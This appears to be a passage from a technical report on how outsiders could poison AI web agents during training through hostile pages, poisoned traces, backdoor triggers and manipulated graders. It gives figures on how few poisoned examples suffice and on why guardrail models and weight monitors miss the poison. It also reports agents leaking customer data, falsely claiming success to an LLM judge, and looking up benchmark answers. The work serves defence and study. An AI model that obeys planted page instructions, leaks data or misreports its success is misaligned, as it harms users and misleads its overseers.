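When obedience has no effect on success, keeping only the successful traces preserves the collecting agent's rate of obedience, on average. If that agent obeys 10% of the time, about 10% of the kept traces will contain the harmful step. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearest when all eight attempts in a group obey and succeed. That group provides no training signal for reinforcement learning, but it gives an imitating model eight examples of obeying and none of not obeying.

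Loss masking doesn't help here, because the collecting agent wrote the harmful step itself, and the developer wants the new model to copy that agent's steps. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that prompt injections can reach a second model this way, through demonstrations in its training data.

### Harmful actions that cost no reward

The attacks most useful to an outsider still let the agent complete its task. Suppose the hidden line tells the agent to send the customer's postcode to a "stock check" address before buying anything. The agent sends it, then puts the cheapest suitable kettle in the basket. A grader that checks only the basket gives the attempt a 1. The outcome reward would be the same without the leak, so the leak doesn't change the attempt's advantage.

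Over a long run, reinforcement learning therefore removes the habit of buying the wrong kettle, since that loses reward, but leaves the habit of leaking postcodes roughly as common as before. If the agent has a limited number of steps, an extra action may slightly reduce its reward, and then training will slowly discourage it. But the outsider can keep the request short, or offer something useful in return, as in the example of the hidden capacities.

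Boisvert and colleagues compared two harmful actions. In one test, they trained models on data in which an agent sent private information to an outside server when it saw a trigger. These models succeeded on ordinary tasks about as often as models trained on clean data, so a developer watching the success rate would miss the problem. In another test, the harmful action was to leave the task and open the attacker's website. The agent did this in 69% of web tasks and completed only 5% of them, which the developer would notice.

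Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether further reinforcement learning would remove the leak. They took a model that leaked data in 99.7% of test tasks containing the trigger and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean shopping tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes through the tasks, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate was still 99.6%. They conclude that an outcome reward does not discourage such behaviour if the agent can still finish the task.

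That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment tests something narrower. None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so nothing prompted the policy to leak, and a grader that punished leaks would have had none to punish. The experiment shows that ordinary training without the trigger does not remove a backdoor. It does not show how fast the rate of leaks would change if the trigger appeared during training.

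One remedy is to score individual steps. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that rewarding only the final output was not enough to make search agents write safe queries. It added a second reward, for which another language model judges each query as safe or unsafe. This lowers the reward for unsafe queries even when the answer is good, but only if the judge recognises the harm. A judge that looks for dangerous topics would probably approve a query that sends a postcode to a stock-checking service.

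Comparing actions more precisely helps less. *StepSafe* (2026) criticizes GRPO for giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, and describes an alternative, GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same point. In the kettle task, GiGPO would compare what the attempts did immediately after reading the listing, which would reduce the noise from lucky and unlucky attempts. But if leaking the postcode never affects the score, the average difference between leaking it and not leaking it is zero, however precise the comparison.

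*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models to use tools safely and then trained them again to be helpful. After the second phase, 84% of the safety gains remained. A policy that rarely takes harmful side actions at the start may therefore still avoid them after training that ignores safety. However, another language model simulated the tool results, and the second phase was ordinary helpfulness training, with no outsider trying to get harmful actions rewarded.

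### How well hostile pages work on finished agents

Most measurements of hostile pages concern agents whose weights no longer change. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, a post by research scientist Yifei Ming, describes one of the clearest. The agents ran on two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and answered questions from BrowseComp, a difficult test that requires many searches. For each of 641 questions, the researchers chose a wrong answer that a stronger model with web search had given. A language model then wrote authoritative-sounding documents to support it. One document, for a question about Facebook's purchase of Instagram, claimed that Google had bought Instagram.

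The researchers first placed a false document directly in the search results. About 80% of the agents' answers then exactly matched the answer in the document, and accuracy fell from above 20% to nearly zero. The document had about the same effect in the first search as in the fifth, although the larger model recovered slightly when the document appeared late. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. After reading the document, they tried to confirm its claim instead of looking for other answers, and often repeated the claim even when they found no support.

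In the second, more realistic test, the researchers added one false document per question to a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, and the agent had to find it by searching. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the documents it found misled it as often as in the first test, it found them for only about 29% of the questions. To simulate an attacker who does not know the exact question, the researchers then wrote three documents for each question, each supporting one fact from it. The success rate was 18.5%.

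These rates depend on the search tool. The researchers used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and so probably favours a document written to match the question. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), which supplied the document collection, reports that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% with BM25 to 70.1% with another search method. A single document may also have less influence when an agent checks many sources. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a study in which agents often weakened the effect of one false page by following up and cross-checking. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add a coordinated entry to the results of every query.

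### Why these rates do not carry over to training

The 80% and 22.9% figures don't estimate how often a hostile page would poison a policy, mainly because an attack succeeds in Salesforce's tests when the agent gives a wrong answer. In training, a grader with the correct answer on file would give that attempt a 0. If some other attempts at the question succeed, the update makes the policy less likely to rely on such a document.

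If the agent believes the document in nearly every attempt, it learns nothing from the group, which could waste a good deal of training. Assuming each of eight attempts has the same independent chance of success, about 14% of groups would contain no correct answer at the original accuracy of 21.9%, rising to 47% at an accuracy of 9.0%. In practice some questions are much harder than others, so both shares would be higher. The planted documents would thus slow learning without putting the attacker's answer into the weights.

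The rates also describe fixed models, while a policy changes throughout training, so no single rate describes it. Rates vary greatly between models. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that swaps facts in documents. On one set of questions, it succeeded in 24% of cases with Qwen-Turbo and 4% with GLM-5.1. A more elaborate attack, AuthChain, succeeded in 58% and 28%, respectively. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), manipulated web content succeeded in 17 of 264 tests with GPT-5.4-nano and 2 of 264 with GPT-5.4-mini.

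Finally, the researchers at Salesforce knew the questions and wrote a document for every one, which an outsider could not normally do for training tasks. Even a correct estimate of how often attempts obey a page would not be enough to predict what the policy learns, because the formula for the push also requires the difference in success rate between attempts that obeyed and attempts that did not. Researchers who study finished agents have no reason to measure that difference.

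### How poisoning differs from prompt injection in use

| | Prompt injection in use | Environment poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm occurs | During the task in which the agent reads the page | After the model's release, perhaps months later |
| What persists | Nothing, unless the agent has a memory | The changed weights, and perhaps habits in models that imitate this one |
| Who is harmed | The user whose agent reads the page | Users who may never have visited it, and the developer |
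| What the outsider must know | Roughly what users will search for | Which pages the training tasks lead to, which actions the agent can take, and how to link the harmful one to success |
| How someone notices | A strange purchase or a false answer | A review of training records, or a test that happens to include the trigger |
| What removing the page does | Ends that page's attack | Prevents further exposure but leaves the weights as they are |

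The two attacks require similar access. *ToolHazard* (2026), which studies attacks on finished agents, assumes that the attacker can change emails, documents, database records or tool outputs, but not the user's request, the system's instructions, the tools or the model. An outsider who attacks during training has the same limits. Boisvert and colleagues add that the attacker must understand what the agent observes and which commands the environment accepts, since training on an invalid command would at best teach the model to produce errors. The attacker does not need the weights or the details of the training run.

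An outsider who attacks finished agents gets feedback, however. A seller can see within hours whether more agents are buying the expensive kettle and rewrite the line if they aren't. In training, the agent may be shopping for an invented customer with a made-up address, so a successful injection earns nothing at the time. The outsider also doesn't learn whether the attempt got a good score, whether the developer kept it, or which future model it might affect. Poisoning is therefore a poor choice for quick fraud and better suited to someone who can wait for a lasting advantage over many users.

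Users sometimes discover an injection because they see its result. Even then, cloaking can hide the cause. *Security of Deep Research Agents* points out that a user who checks a report's citations finds clean pages. In training, no user is waiting for the result. A program records the score and moves on to the next task, and the usual measure of progress may look excellent. In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, models that had learned to leak data completed far more tasks than they had before training.

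Attacks on agents with memory fall between these two. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies an attacker who adds text to one tool result in one session. The agent saves notes when the session ends, so the text can influence later sessions without further action by the attacker. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that write their own security rules from past incidents. One harmful trajectory was enough to create an overly broad rule, which made the agent refuse legitimate requests. Later normal use weakened the effect but did not remove the rule. The attack failed if the agent ignored the original injection. In both cases the harm outlasts the page, but it is stored as text that a developer can read and delete, whereas harm stored in a model's weights can't be removed this way.

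More training does not reliably solve the problem either. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the harmful behaviour still appeared in more than 90% of tests with the trigger. Those models had first been trained on data that was a quarter or half poisoned, far more than most outsiders could arrange. But *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes VisualTrap, a backdoor in agents that operate graphical interfaces, which also survived later training on clean data.

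Poisoning can also make prompt injection easier. Boisvert and colleagues measured how often a model obeyed a particular injection before and after it learned from an agent that had obeyed it. The rate rose from 17% to 100% in a test with shopping tools and from 41% to 91.65% on websites. These models still had to read the injected text again before they did harm, so deleting it everywhere would have stopped the attack, but the outsider could put it back on any page that the finished agent might read. If training has instead taught a general habit of obeying instructions on web pages, other people's injections will work better too, so the original outsider does not need to return.

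## Judging how much hostile content is enough

Researchers have measured how much hostile content it takes to poison a model that imitates recorded attempts, and in one setting 100 examples were enough. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for a model that learns on live pages from its own scored attempts. A developer planning to train this way has to estimate the amount from the imitation experiments and theory about much simpler agents.

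### Poisoning the agent that collects the traces

The imitation figures come from *Malice in Agentland*, which Boisvert and colleagues presented at a conference in May 2026. They considered an attacker who supplies poisoned traces directly, one who releases a base model containing a backdoor, and one who controls only a web page or tool that the developer's agent uses. An outsider can use only the last method, which they call environment poisoning.

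In the paper, the "teacher" is the agent that collects the traces, and the "student" is the smaller model that imitates them. The attacker adds a trigger and a hidden instruction to what the teacher observes, so that the student learns to connect the trigger with the harmful action.

Boisvert and colleagues tried this in two test environments. One was τ-Bench, where agents use tools to serve customers of a simulated shop. The attacker controlled a tool that looked like a compliance log. The attacker used its output to tell the agent to send the customer's name, address and email before continuing, and to warn that skipping this step would lock the system.

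WebArena is a set of replica websites. The attacker hid a notice in the pages telling AI agents that the content was unavailable until they registered their goal at a certain address. Hundreds of exploring agents, all running Llama 3.1 70B but with different assigned personalities, browsed the sites without a set task. After every four steps, up to forty, another copy of the model wrote a goal to fit what the explorer had done. A further copy judged whether the trace made sense for that goal, and the researchers kept only high-scoring traces. A harmful step therefore reached the student only if it made it through both the goal writing and the judging.

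| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Student | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| Tasks with a leak when the injected text was present | 100% | 91.65% |

A Qwen student trained on clean τ-Bench data completed 41.7% of the tasks, and the poisoned student completed 43.8%, so the developer would have no reason to be suspicious of the poisoned student's score.

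The researchers tested the students with the whole injected instruction still in place, so these results do not show that a student would later leak data in response to a harmless-looking phrase alone. They demonstrated this behavior only by putting poisoned examples directly into the dataset, with a privacy notice and a passage about website accessibility as the triggers.

The 5% and 2.3% are shares of the finished dataset. Producing the poisoned examples would have taken more page loads than there are examples, because the teacher had to load the page and obey it, and the trace then had to pass the filters. If the teacher obeyed half of the time and the filters kept half of those traces, 1,242 examples would take about 5,000 loads. The researchers could place their text wherever they liked, but an outsider would have to draw the teacher to their page that many times.

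### How few examples were enough

To find the minimum, Boisvert and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned examples they inserted directly.

| Setting | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above 0% |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, 20 more examples raised the leak rate from about 1% to 97%. With such a steep threshold, a filter that removes half of the poison could stop the attack almost completely or make no visible difference, depending on how much poison there was at the start. A small pilot run could also look clean when the full run would not.

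These datasets are small, and a developer with a larger one needs to know whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share. Suppose a developer collects traces for the 20,000 tasks in the earlier estimate, with eight attempts at each, and keeps half of all traces. For an outsider's page on one topic,

poisoned traces = tasks on the topic × attempts per task × share that retrieve the page × share of those that obey × share kept

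Zhang and colleagues measured "recurrence", the fraction of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page, which is close to the third term. They warn that recurrence measures only reach, because the agent may still rank the page low or truncate it. With a recurrence of 60%, an obedience rate of 40% and half of the traces kept, each task produces 8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.96 poisoned traces on average.

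If 100 examples are enough regardless of the dataset's size, the outsider needs a page that is relevant to about 104 tasks. That seems possible for a well-placed thread about a popular product. If the poison must make up 2.5% of the 80,000 kept traces, the outsider needs 2,000 examples and about 2,080 relevant tasks, more than a tenth of the run. Few individual pages could be relevant to that many tasks.

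The evidence does not settle whether the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents. In their own tests, the WebArena dataset was about eleven times as large as the one for τ-Bench, and a working backdoor took two to six times as many poisoned examples. Neither the number nor the share stayed constant, but the tasks and triggers also differed. Until someone varies dataset size alone, it is safer to assume that the number matters, since the attack would then be easier.

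Larger models were no harder to poison. With 5% poisoned data on τ-Bench, a student with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, while students with 7, 14 and 32 billion all did so in more than 99%. A developer who tests for poisoning on a small model may therefore underestimate the risk to a larger one.

The wording of the trigger also mattered. On WebArena, again with 5% poisoned data, a fluent 100-token passage produced leaks in 98.2% of tasks. A string of random-looking codes of the same length produced leaks in 8.4%, rising to 59% when a quarter of the data was poisoned. Reviewers who look for strange strings would therefore be looking for the least effective triggers.

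The backdoor could also work on tasks unrelated to the poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues trained student models on the shop tasks and tested them on airline customer service. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 7-billion-parameter student still leaked data in 82% of tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter student leaked it in only 1%. An outsider who can poison only shopping tasks may therefore affect how a model behaves on other kinds of tasks.

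### Screening the traces and watching the student

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models on the data from the poisoned environments. These are language models that other developers trained to flag harmful content.

| Guardrail model | WebArena: poison caught | WebArena: clean data flagged | τ-Bench: poison caught | τ-Bench: clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
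| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard's result on WebArena is the best of these, but filtering with it would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data. Boisvert and colleagues point out that this is more than the 225 poisoned examples at which leaks began. That comparison is only suggestive, because the 225 comes from direct poisoning with a different trigger, and they do not report training a student on the filtered data.

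On τ-Bench, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged the addresses and card numbers that customers normally give a shop. The researchers counted a poisoned trace as caught only if the model flagged the injected text, and calculated that 158 of the 200 poisoned traces would remain. A developer who discarded every trace with any flag would probably remove more than the other 42, but would also lose half of the clean data.

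AprielGuard caught only 3.2% of the poisoned examples inserted directly into the WebArena data. Those examples contained the trigger and the leak but no injected instruction, so AprielGuard probably detects the instruction rather than the leak. A developer who finds an injection in a trace should discard the whole trace, because deleting only the suspicious sentences would leave the harmful step in the data and make it harder to detect.

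The researchers also monitored the trained students with guardrails that stopped a task when they detected a problem. On τ-Bench, the students still leaked data in every task. On WebArena, the leak rate was 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian, compared with 91.65% without a guardrail.

The last defence, Watch the Weights, looks inside the model. It finds the main directions in which training changed the weights, measures how strongly normal inputs line up with them, and flags inputs outside that range. Boisvert and colleagues tried it on models that they had poisoned directly and then trained on clean data. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the clean τ-Bench tasks and all the clean WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the examples they used to define normal behaviour, which differed too much from the test tasks. A developer might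 get fewer false alarms with examples closer to users' tasks, but would need to know in advance what users will ask for.

Boisvert and colleagues say the guardrails failed because they checked each message separately. A message containing a customer's address can look the same whether it goes to a delivery company, as the job requires, or leaks to a stranger's server. The researchers recommend defences that take into account the whole interaction and the user's goal.

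### Nobody has tested scored attempts on hostile pages

The main limit of these experiments is that the students learned by imitation rather than by visiting the hostile pages, trying different actions and learning from the scores. The later GRPO training, which left the leak rate at 99.6%, does not remove this limit, because its tasks contained no trigger. It also probably did not start with a student from the poisoned environment, since its starting model had the same success and leak rates as the model that Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned directly.

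As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study in which researchers altered web pages while a language model learned from its own scored attempts. *Backdoors in RLVR* describes a similar attack, but the attacker poisons the tasks rather than web pages. When the trigger appears in a task, harmful answers earn a positive reward and refusals a penalty, so each update strengthens the backdoor. A website owner could do this only if the developer took both tasks and answers from the site.

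*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Khattar and colleagues on models that continue reinforcement learning while in use. Injected prompts amplified the harmful tendencies the models already had, which is evidence that an outsider's text can change weights through reinforcement learning. But an attacker who plants text on a website has much less control than one who injects prompts, because the agent has to find the page, act on it and then finish a task.

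Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by putting the registration notice from WebArena on some pages during GRPO training and varying whether obeying it helps the agent. We can use the groups worked through in the previous section to predict when obedience would spread, but nobody knows how many page loads that would take.

### What theory says an attacker can force

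Theorists usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. A website owner controls some of these probabilities, which are called transitions.

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha and colleagues studied an attacker who knows all the transitions and rewards and can change either. The attacker tries to make the agent adopt a complete policy of the attacker's choosing, with as little tampering as possible. They proved that this is possible under fairly mild conditions, and calculated upper and lower limits on how much the attacker must change. The attack works by making the chosen policy the best one available, so an agent that is better at finding the best policy is no safer.

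In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021), Xu and colleagues describe an attacker that changes only the transitions, not the rewards. It changes them a little at a time to steer the agent towards a policy the attacker has chosen. If the attacker cannot inspect the agent's internals, it can prepare the attack on a substitute agent and then transfer it.

The Daze attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* does not even require knowledge of the task. The attacker's simulator behaves normally most of the time but follows three extra rules:

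1. At a rate the attacker chooses, the simulator adds a trigger to what the agent sees.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator continues as though the trigger had never appeared.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for a while and carries out random actions instead.

The proof depends on the assumption that acting at random is never the best policy. In symbols, there is always some action *a* in a state *s* for which

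Q(s, a) ≥ average of Q(s, a′) over random actions a′

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking an action. Refusing the attacker's action leads to a spell of random behaviour, while complying costs nothing. If each random step has an 80% chance of leading to another, the spell lasts five steps on average. The best policy is therefore to comply when the trigger appears and do the task properly otherwise. This gives the attacker a working backdoor and good performance on ordinary tests.

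The attack worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and carried over to a real wheeled robot. The robot normally waited for another robot to cross an intersection, but when the trigger appeared, it accelerated and crashed.

A shop could copy this scheme with a banner that asks visitors to confirm their postcode. If the agent ignores the banner, the "add to basket" button starts adding the wrong products, and the attempt fails.

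| Assumption in the theory | An outsider with a few websites |
|---|---|
| The attacker can change what actions do throughout the environment | Can do so only on those sites, and the agent can leave |
| The attacker knows the environment or can practise on a substitute | Can practise on public agents, but does not know the tasks or the grader |
| The attacker does not need to see or change rewards (Daze only) | Holds |
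| The attacker chooses how often the trigger appears | Can put it on every page of those sites, but does not control how often agents visit |
| The agent learns the best policy | Uncertain, since a training run is finite and developers limit each update |

How much hostile content is enough depends most on whether the agent can leave the site. If the kettle shop's buttons don't work properly, the agent can buy the same kettle elsewhere and still succeed, and it may learn to avoid the shop. The threat is more serious when a task can be completed only on the outsider's site, as happens when a developer writes tasks from the site's own pages. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing tasks that can be completed on more than one site.

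The theory also concerns the best possible policy, which takes the right action even in situations it rarely encounters. It does not establish how many encounters a real policy needs before it learns. An agent in an Atari game has at most 18 actions to choose from, so it will soon try the attacker's by accident. A language model, however, may never send a postcode to a shop unless something on the page suggests it. The attacker therefore has to get the model to obey in some attempts before the reward can reinforce obedience.

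*Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, gives one estimate of how much corrupted training data is enough in reinforcement learning. It studies developers who train an agent alongside other people's agents, one of which belongs to the attacker. The attacker's agent influences the victim only by making legitimate moves in the shared environment that subtly reward bad habits. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its peak and reduced the victim's returns by 80%.

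This attacker resembles someone who runs a chatbot or forum account that agents meet in training. But 3% is a large share for an outsider on the web. In the run with 1.6 million page loads, it would be 48,000 loads, or 300 times as many as a site with a 0.01% share receives. An ordinary shop could not reach that number, though the operator of a major platform could. The 3% figure comes from an attack that worked on a different kind of agent, so developers can't assume a smaller share is safe.

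### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers often train a model in several stages, so a backdoor that an outsider plants in one stage has to survive the later ones. Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors were still active in over 90% of tests after clean imitation training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results.

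Their attacker releases a backdoored model for coding agents. When the model sees the comment "TEST MODE" in code, it uploads a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker. An unsuspecting developer then trains the model on 5,000 clean traces and then with GRPO on 1,600 programming tasks. The researchers measured how often the model tried to upload the file in 100 test situations that contained the trigger.

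| Model | After planting the backdoor | After clean imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean imitation removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the largest model's uploads rose from 6 to 12 in 100 situations during GRPO, an increase that could be due to chance.

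Zhan and colleagues explain the effect of clean training with an approximation for a single update:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the harmful command. Each gradient is the direction in weight space that increases a loss fastest, and the product in brackets is positive when the two point in similar directions. Training on clean data then strengthens the backdoor, but weakens it if the gradients point in opposing directions. A backdoor that starts stronger also lasts longer. Among variants with similar gradients, the initially weakest kept a success rate of 23% after clean imitation and the initially strongest kept up to 95%. This could help explain the disagreement with Boisvert and colleagues, whose backdoors came from data that was a quarter or half poisoned, but the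 two studies also used different tasks and amounts of training.

An attacker who holds the model can exploit this formula. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their backdoored models before release to strengthen the backdoor and align the gradients. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept a success rate of 74% after clean imitation and 76% after GRPO. These higher figures do not apply to an outsider on the web, because a website owner cannot calculate gradients for someone else's model. Planting a backdoor can also visibly damage a model's performance. The 30-billion-parameter model went from solving 33.7% of its test problems to solving 6.7%.

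GRPO's weak effect on existing backdoors does apply to web agents, at least when the later tasks don't contain the trigger. A developer might collect traces on the live web, train a model to imitate them, and then run reinforcement learning on sealed website replicas. The replicas would keep out new hostile pages, but the model could still carry a backdoor from the traces, so the developer has to check the traces as well as the replicas.

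Poison can also enter earlier, during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, in three stages ending with GRPO. The attacker knew nothing about the training and could only add documents. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's address, so the attacker could change the script at any time.

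The most effective documents described the harmful action as normal rather than showing an agent taking it, for example in a note about a software update that made a certain file path trigger the download. When the triggers were ordinary-looking file paths, the attack's success rate on the largest model (4 billion parameters) was 92.7% after all three stages, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

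Hu and colleagues counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt ran the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%, and 0.35% could produce the 10.5%. The reported percentages are still worrying for an agent that thousands of people use, but they are not comparable with the leak rates in *Malice in Agentland*.

The attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The largest model ran the command in some tests even when the poison was only 0.0005% of the text, or 500,000 tokens. One determined person could publish that much in about 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

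This result does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning on live pages, where loss masking keeps the model from learning a false description word for word, as it would in pretraining. But an outsider can publish one page to target both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a developer who keeps the live web out of reinforcement learning may still start from a model pretrained on that page.

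## Keeping outsiders from deciding the reward

The kettle seller controlled only a page, so they had to hide the capacities to make obedience lead to success in the task. An outsider who can also influence the grader can make it reward obedience directly. When four of eight attempts obeyed the seller's hidden line and an accurate grader failed them, the net push towards obedience was −4. If the grader instead accepts the seller's claim about which kettle is cheapest, the scores swap and the push is +4.

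The seller doesn't have to fool the grader every time, because training makes obedience more likely whenever the grader accepts obedient attempts more often than the others. Suppose the page fools the grader in 20% of the attempts that obey it. Early in training, when perhaps 10% of ordinary attempts succeed, obeying the page earns more reward on average than ignoring it. Once ordinary attempts succeed 60% of the time, obeying earns less, and the policy begins to obey less often, provided that some attempts still ignore the page. Hard tasks are therefore the most vulnerable. The problem is also hard to notice, because a developer tracking the average reward will see that average rise.

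### When a model judges the attempt

Many web tasks have no single answer that a program could check, so developers have another language model judge whether an agent's attempt succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with six human experts on 1,302 attempts by agents based on four models, at tasks ranging from online shopping to office work. The experts labelled the attempts as successes or failures and noted any unnecessary actions that could have side effects.

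| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written for each task | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, given the text of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, given a screenshot of the final page | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3, given a summary of how the pages changed | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the grader accepted. No model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30 of every 100 accepted attempts were failures. The rules accepted fewer failures but rejected many successful attempts, for example because the agent answered in a full sentence when the rule accepted only the name of a national park.

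Random mistakes by the judges mostly slow training down, because they affect obedient and disobedient attempts alike. A mistake that an outsider can trigger is more serious, and the judges' tendency to believe the agent could allow this. In one task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. An outsider may therefore be able to mislead the judge by misleading only the agent. If a page leads the agent to believe that an expensive kettle is the cheapest, the agent will repeat this in its reasoning, and the judge may agree.

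Lù and colleagues measured the errors judges make when no one has planted text to sway them, so their figures don't show how often such an attack would work. But outsiders have already tried something similar. The page that Unit 42 found contained instructions for an AI advertisement reviewer.

One defence is to show the judge less of the page. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 64.5% when it had the final screenshot, 61.5% when it had the page's text, and 60.7% when it had only the agent's actions and reasoning. Withholding the page lowered precision only slightly, but recall fell to 73.9%, from 78.3% with the screenshot and 86.1% with the text. Replacing the page's text with a screenshot hides the seller's white-on-white line from the judge. Neither change helps if the agent copies the seller's claim into its reasoning.

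A judge is also bad at detecting harmful extra actions, such as sending a customer's postcode to a stranger. When the same model was asked to flag side effects, only about 7% of its flags were correct, so a developer who subtracted reward for each flag would mostly punish innocent attempts.

Long attempts make judging harder. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that two earlier judging methods agreed with humans much less often as attempts by OpenAI's Operator agent grew longer. The paper's own method still agreed fairly well with humans at 80 steps. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in one attempt, and each extra page gives another site owner a chance to influence what the judge reads.

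### When a program inspects a live site

A program can check the result directly, for example by looking for the right kettle in the basket. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that such checks, as in the computer-use test OSWorld, depend only on the final state, not on how the agent reached it. They would therefore miss the leaked postcode.

The check's reliability depends on who runs the site. WebArena hosts its own shop, so its program inspects pages from a server the researchers control. On a live shop, the same program reads whatever the seller's server sends. The seller could show the cheap kettle in the basket of every visitor who signed up for marketing emails, and an empty basket to everyone else. The policy would then learn to sign up, even though the developer's program worked as designed.

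A database that the developer controls offers better evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, gives its judge the criteria for completing the task and a list of differences in the database records. Three experts labelled 100 attempts using the same information to see whether they agreed with the judge. The database differences let them trace a wrong record back to the action that caused it.

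Shops won't give a developer access to their order databases, so the closest substitute on a live site is the developer's own log of what the browser sent. Outsiders can't rewrite this log, and it can prove that the agent asked to buy a certain item number, but not that the shop registered the order.

### Stale and edited answers

For questions with a definite answer, the grader can ignore the site and compare the agent's reply with a stored answer. But the stored answer also came from a source and may be out of date. Suppose a developer records a kettle's lowest price as £27 in March and trains the policy in June, when the price is £24. In seven attempts, the agent reads the shop's page, answers £24 and scores 0. In the eighth, it finds an old forum post, answers £27 and scores 1, which gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65. The update teaches the policy to prefer old forum posts to the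 shop's page.

The effect of an edit depends on when the outsider makes it. If someone edits a source after the developer has recorded the answer, attempts that rely on the edited source fail, and the policy learns to use other sources, an outcome a competitor might want. If the edit comes first, the developer stores the false claim as the answer, and the grader rewards every attempt that repeats it. Developers who generate tasks automatically from fresh pages are especially exposed, because one edit can reach both the question writer and the agent.

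Lù and colleagues' results suggest that answers from live sites are hard to check even without an attacker. The official rules had a precision of 25% on AssistantBench, whose tasks use real websites, compared with 79% to 100% on the other four benchmarks. But AssistantBench supplied only 33 tasks, and outdated answers are just one possible cause of the low precision.

A developer can catch many stale answers by looking for groups in which most attempts agree with one another but not with the stored answer. If seven attempts reply £24 and the stored answer is different, the developer has good reason to check the shop again. This check doesn't catch an edit made before the answer was stored, because the stored answer and the agents' replies then agree.

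### Answers the agent can look up

When the questions come from a public dataset, someone has often published the answers too. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that point to a benchmark's files, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Their main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, which records every search and page it uses.

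On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved a published answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. The table compares the accuracy of its provisional answers just before and after it read a page with the solution.

| Question set | Times the agent read the answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 56 | 18% | 82% |
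| MedQA | 39 | 8% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% |

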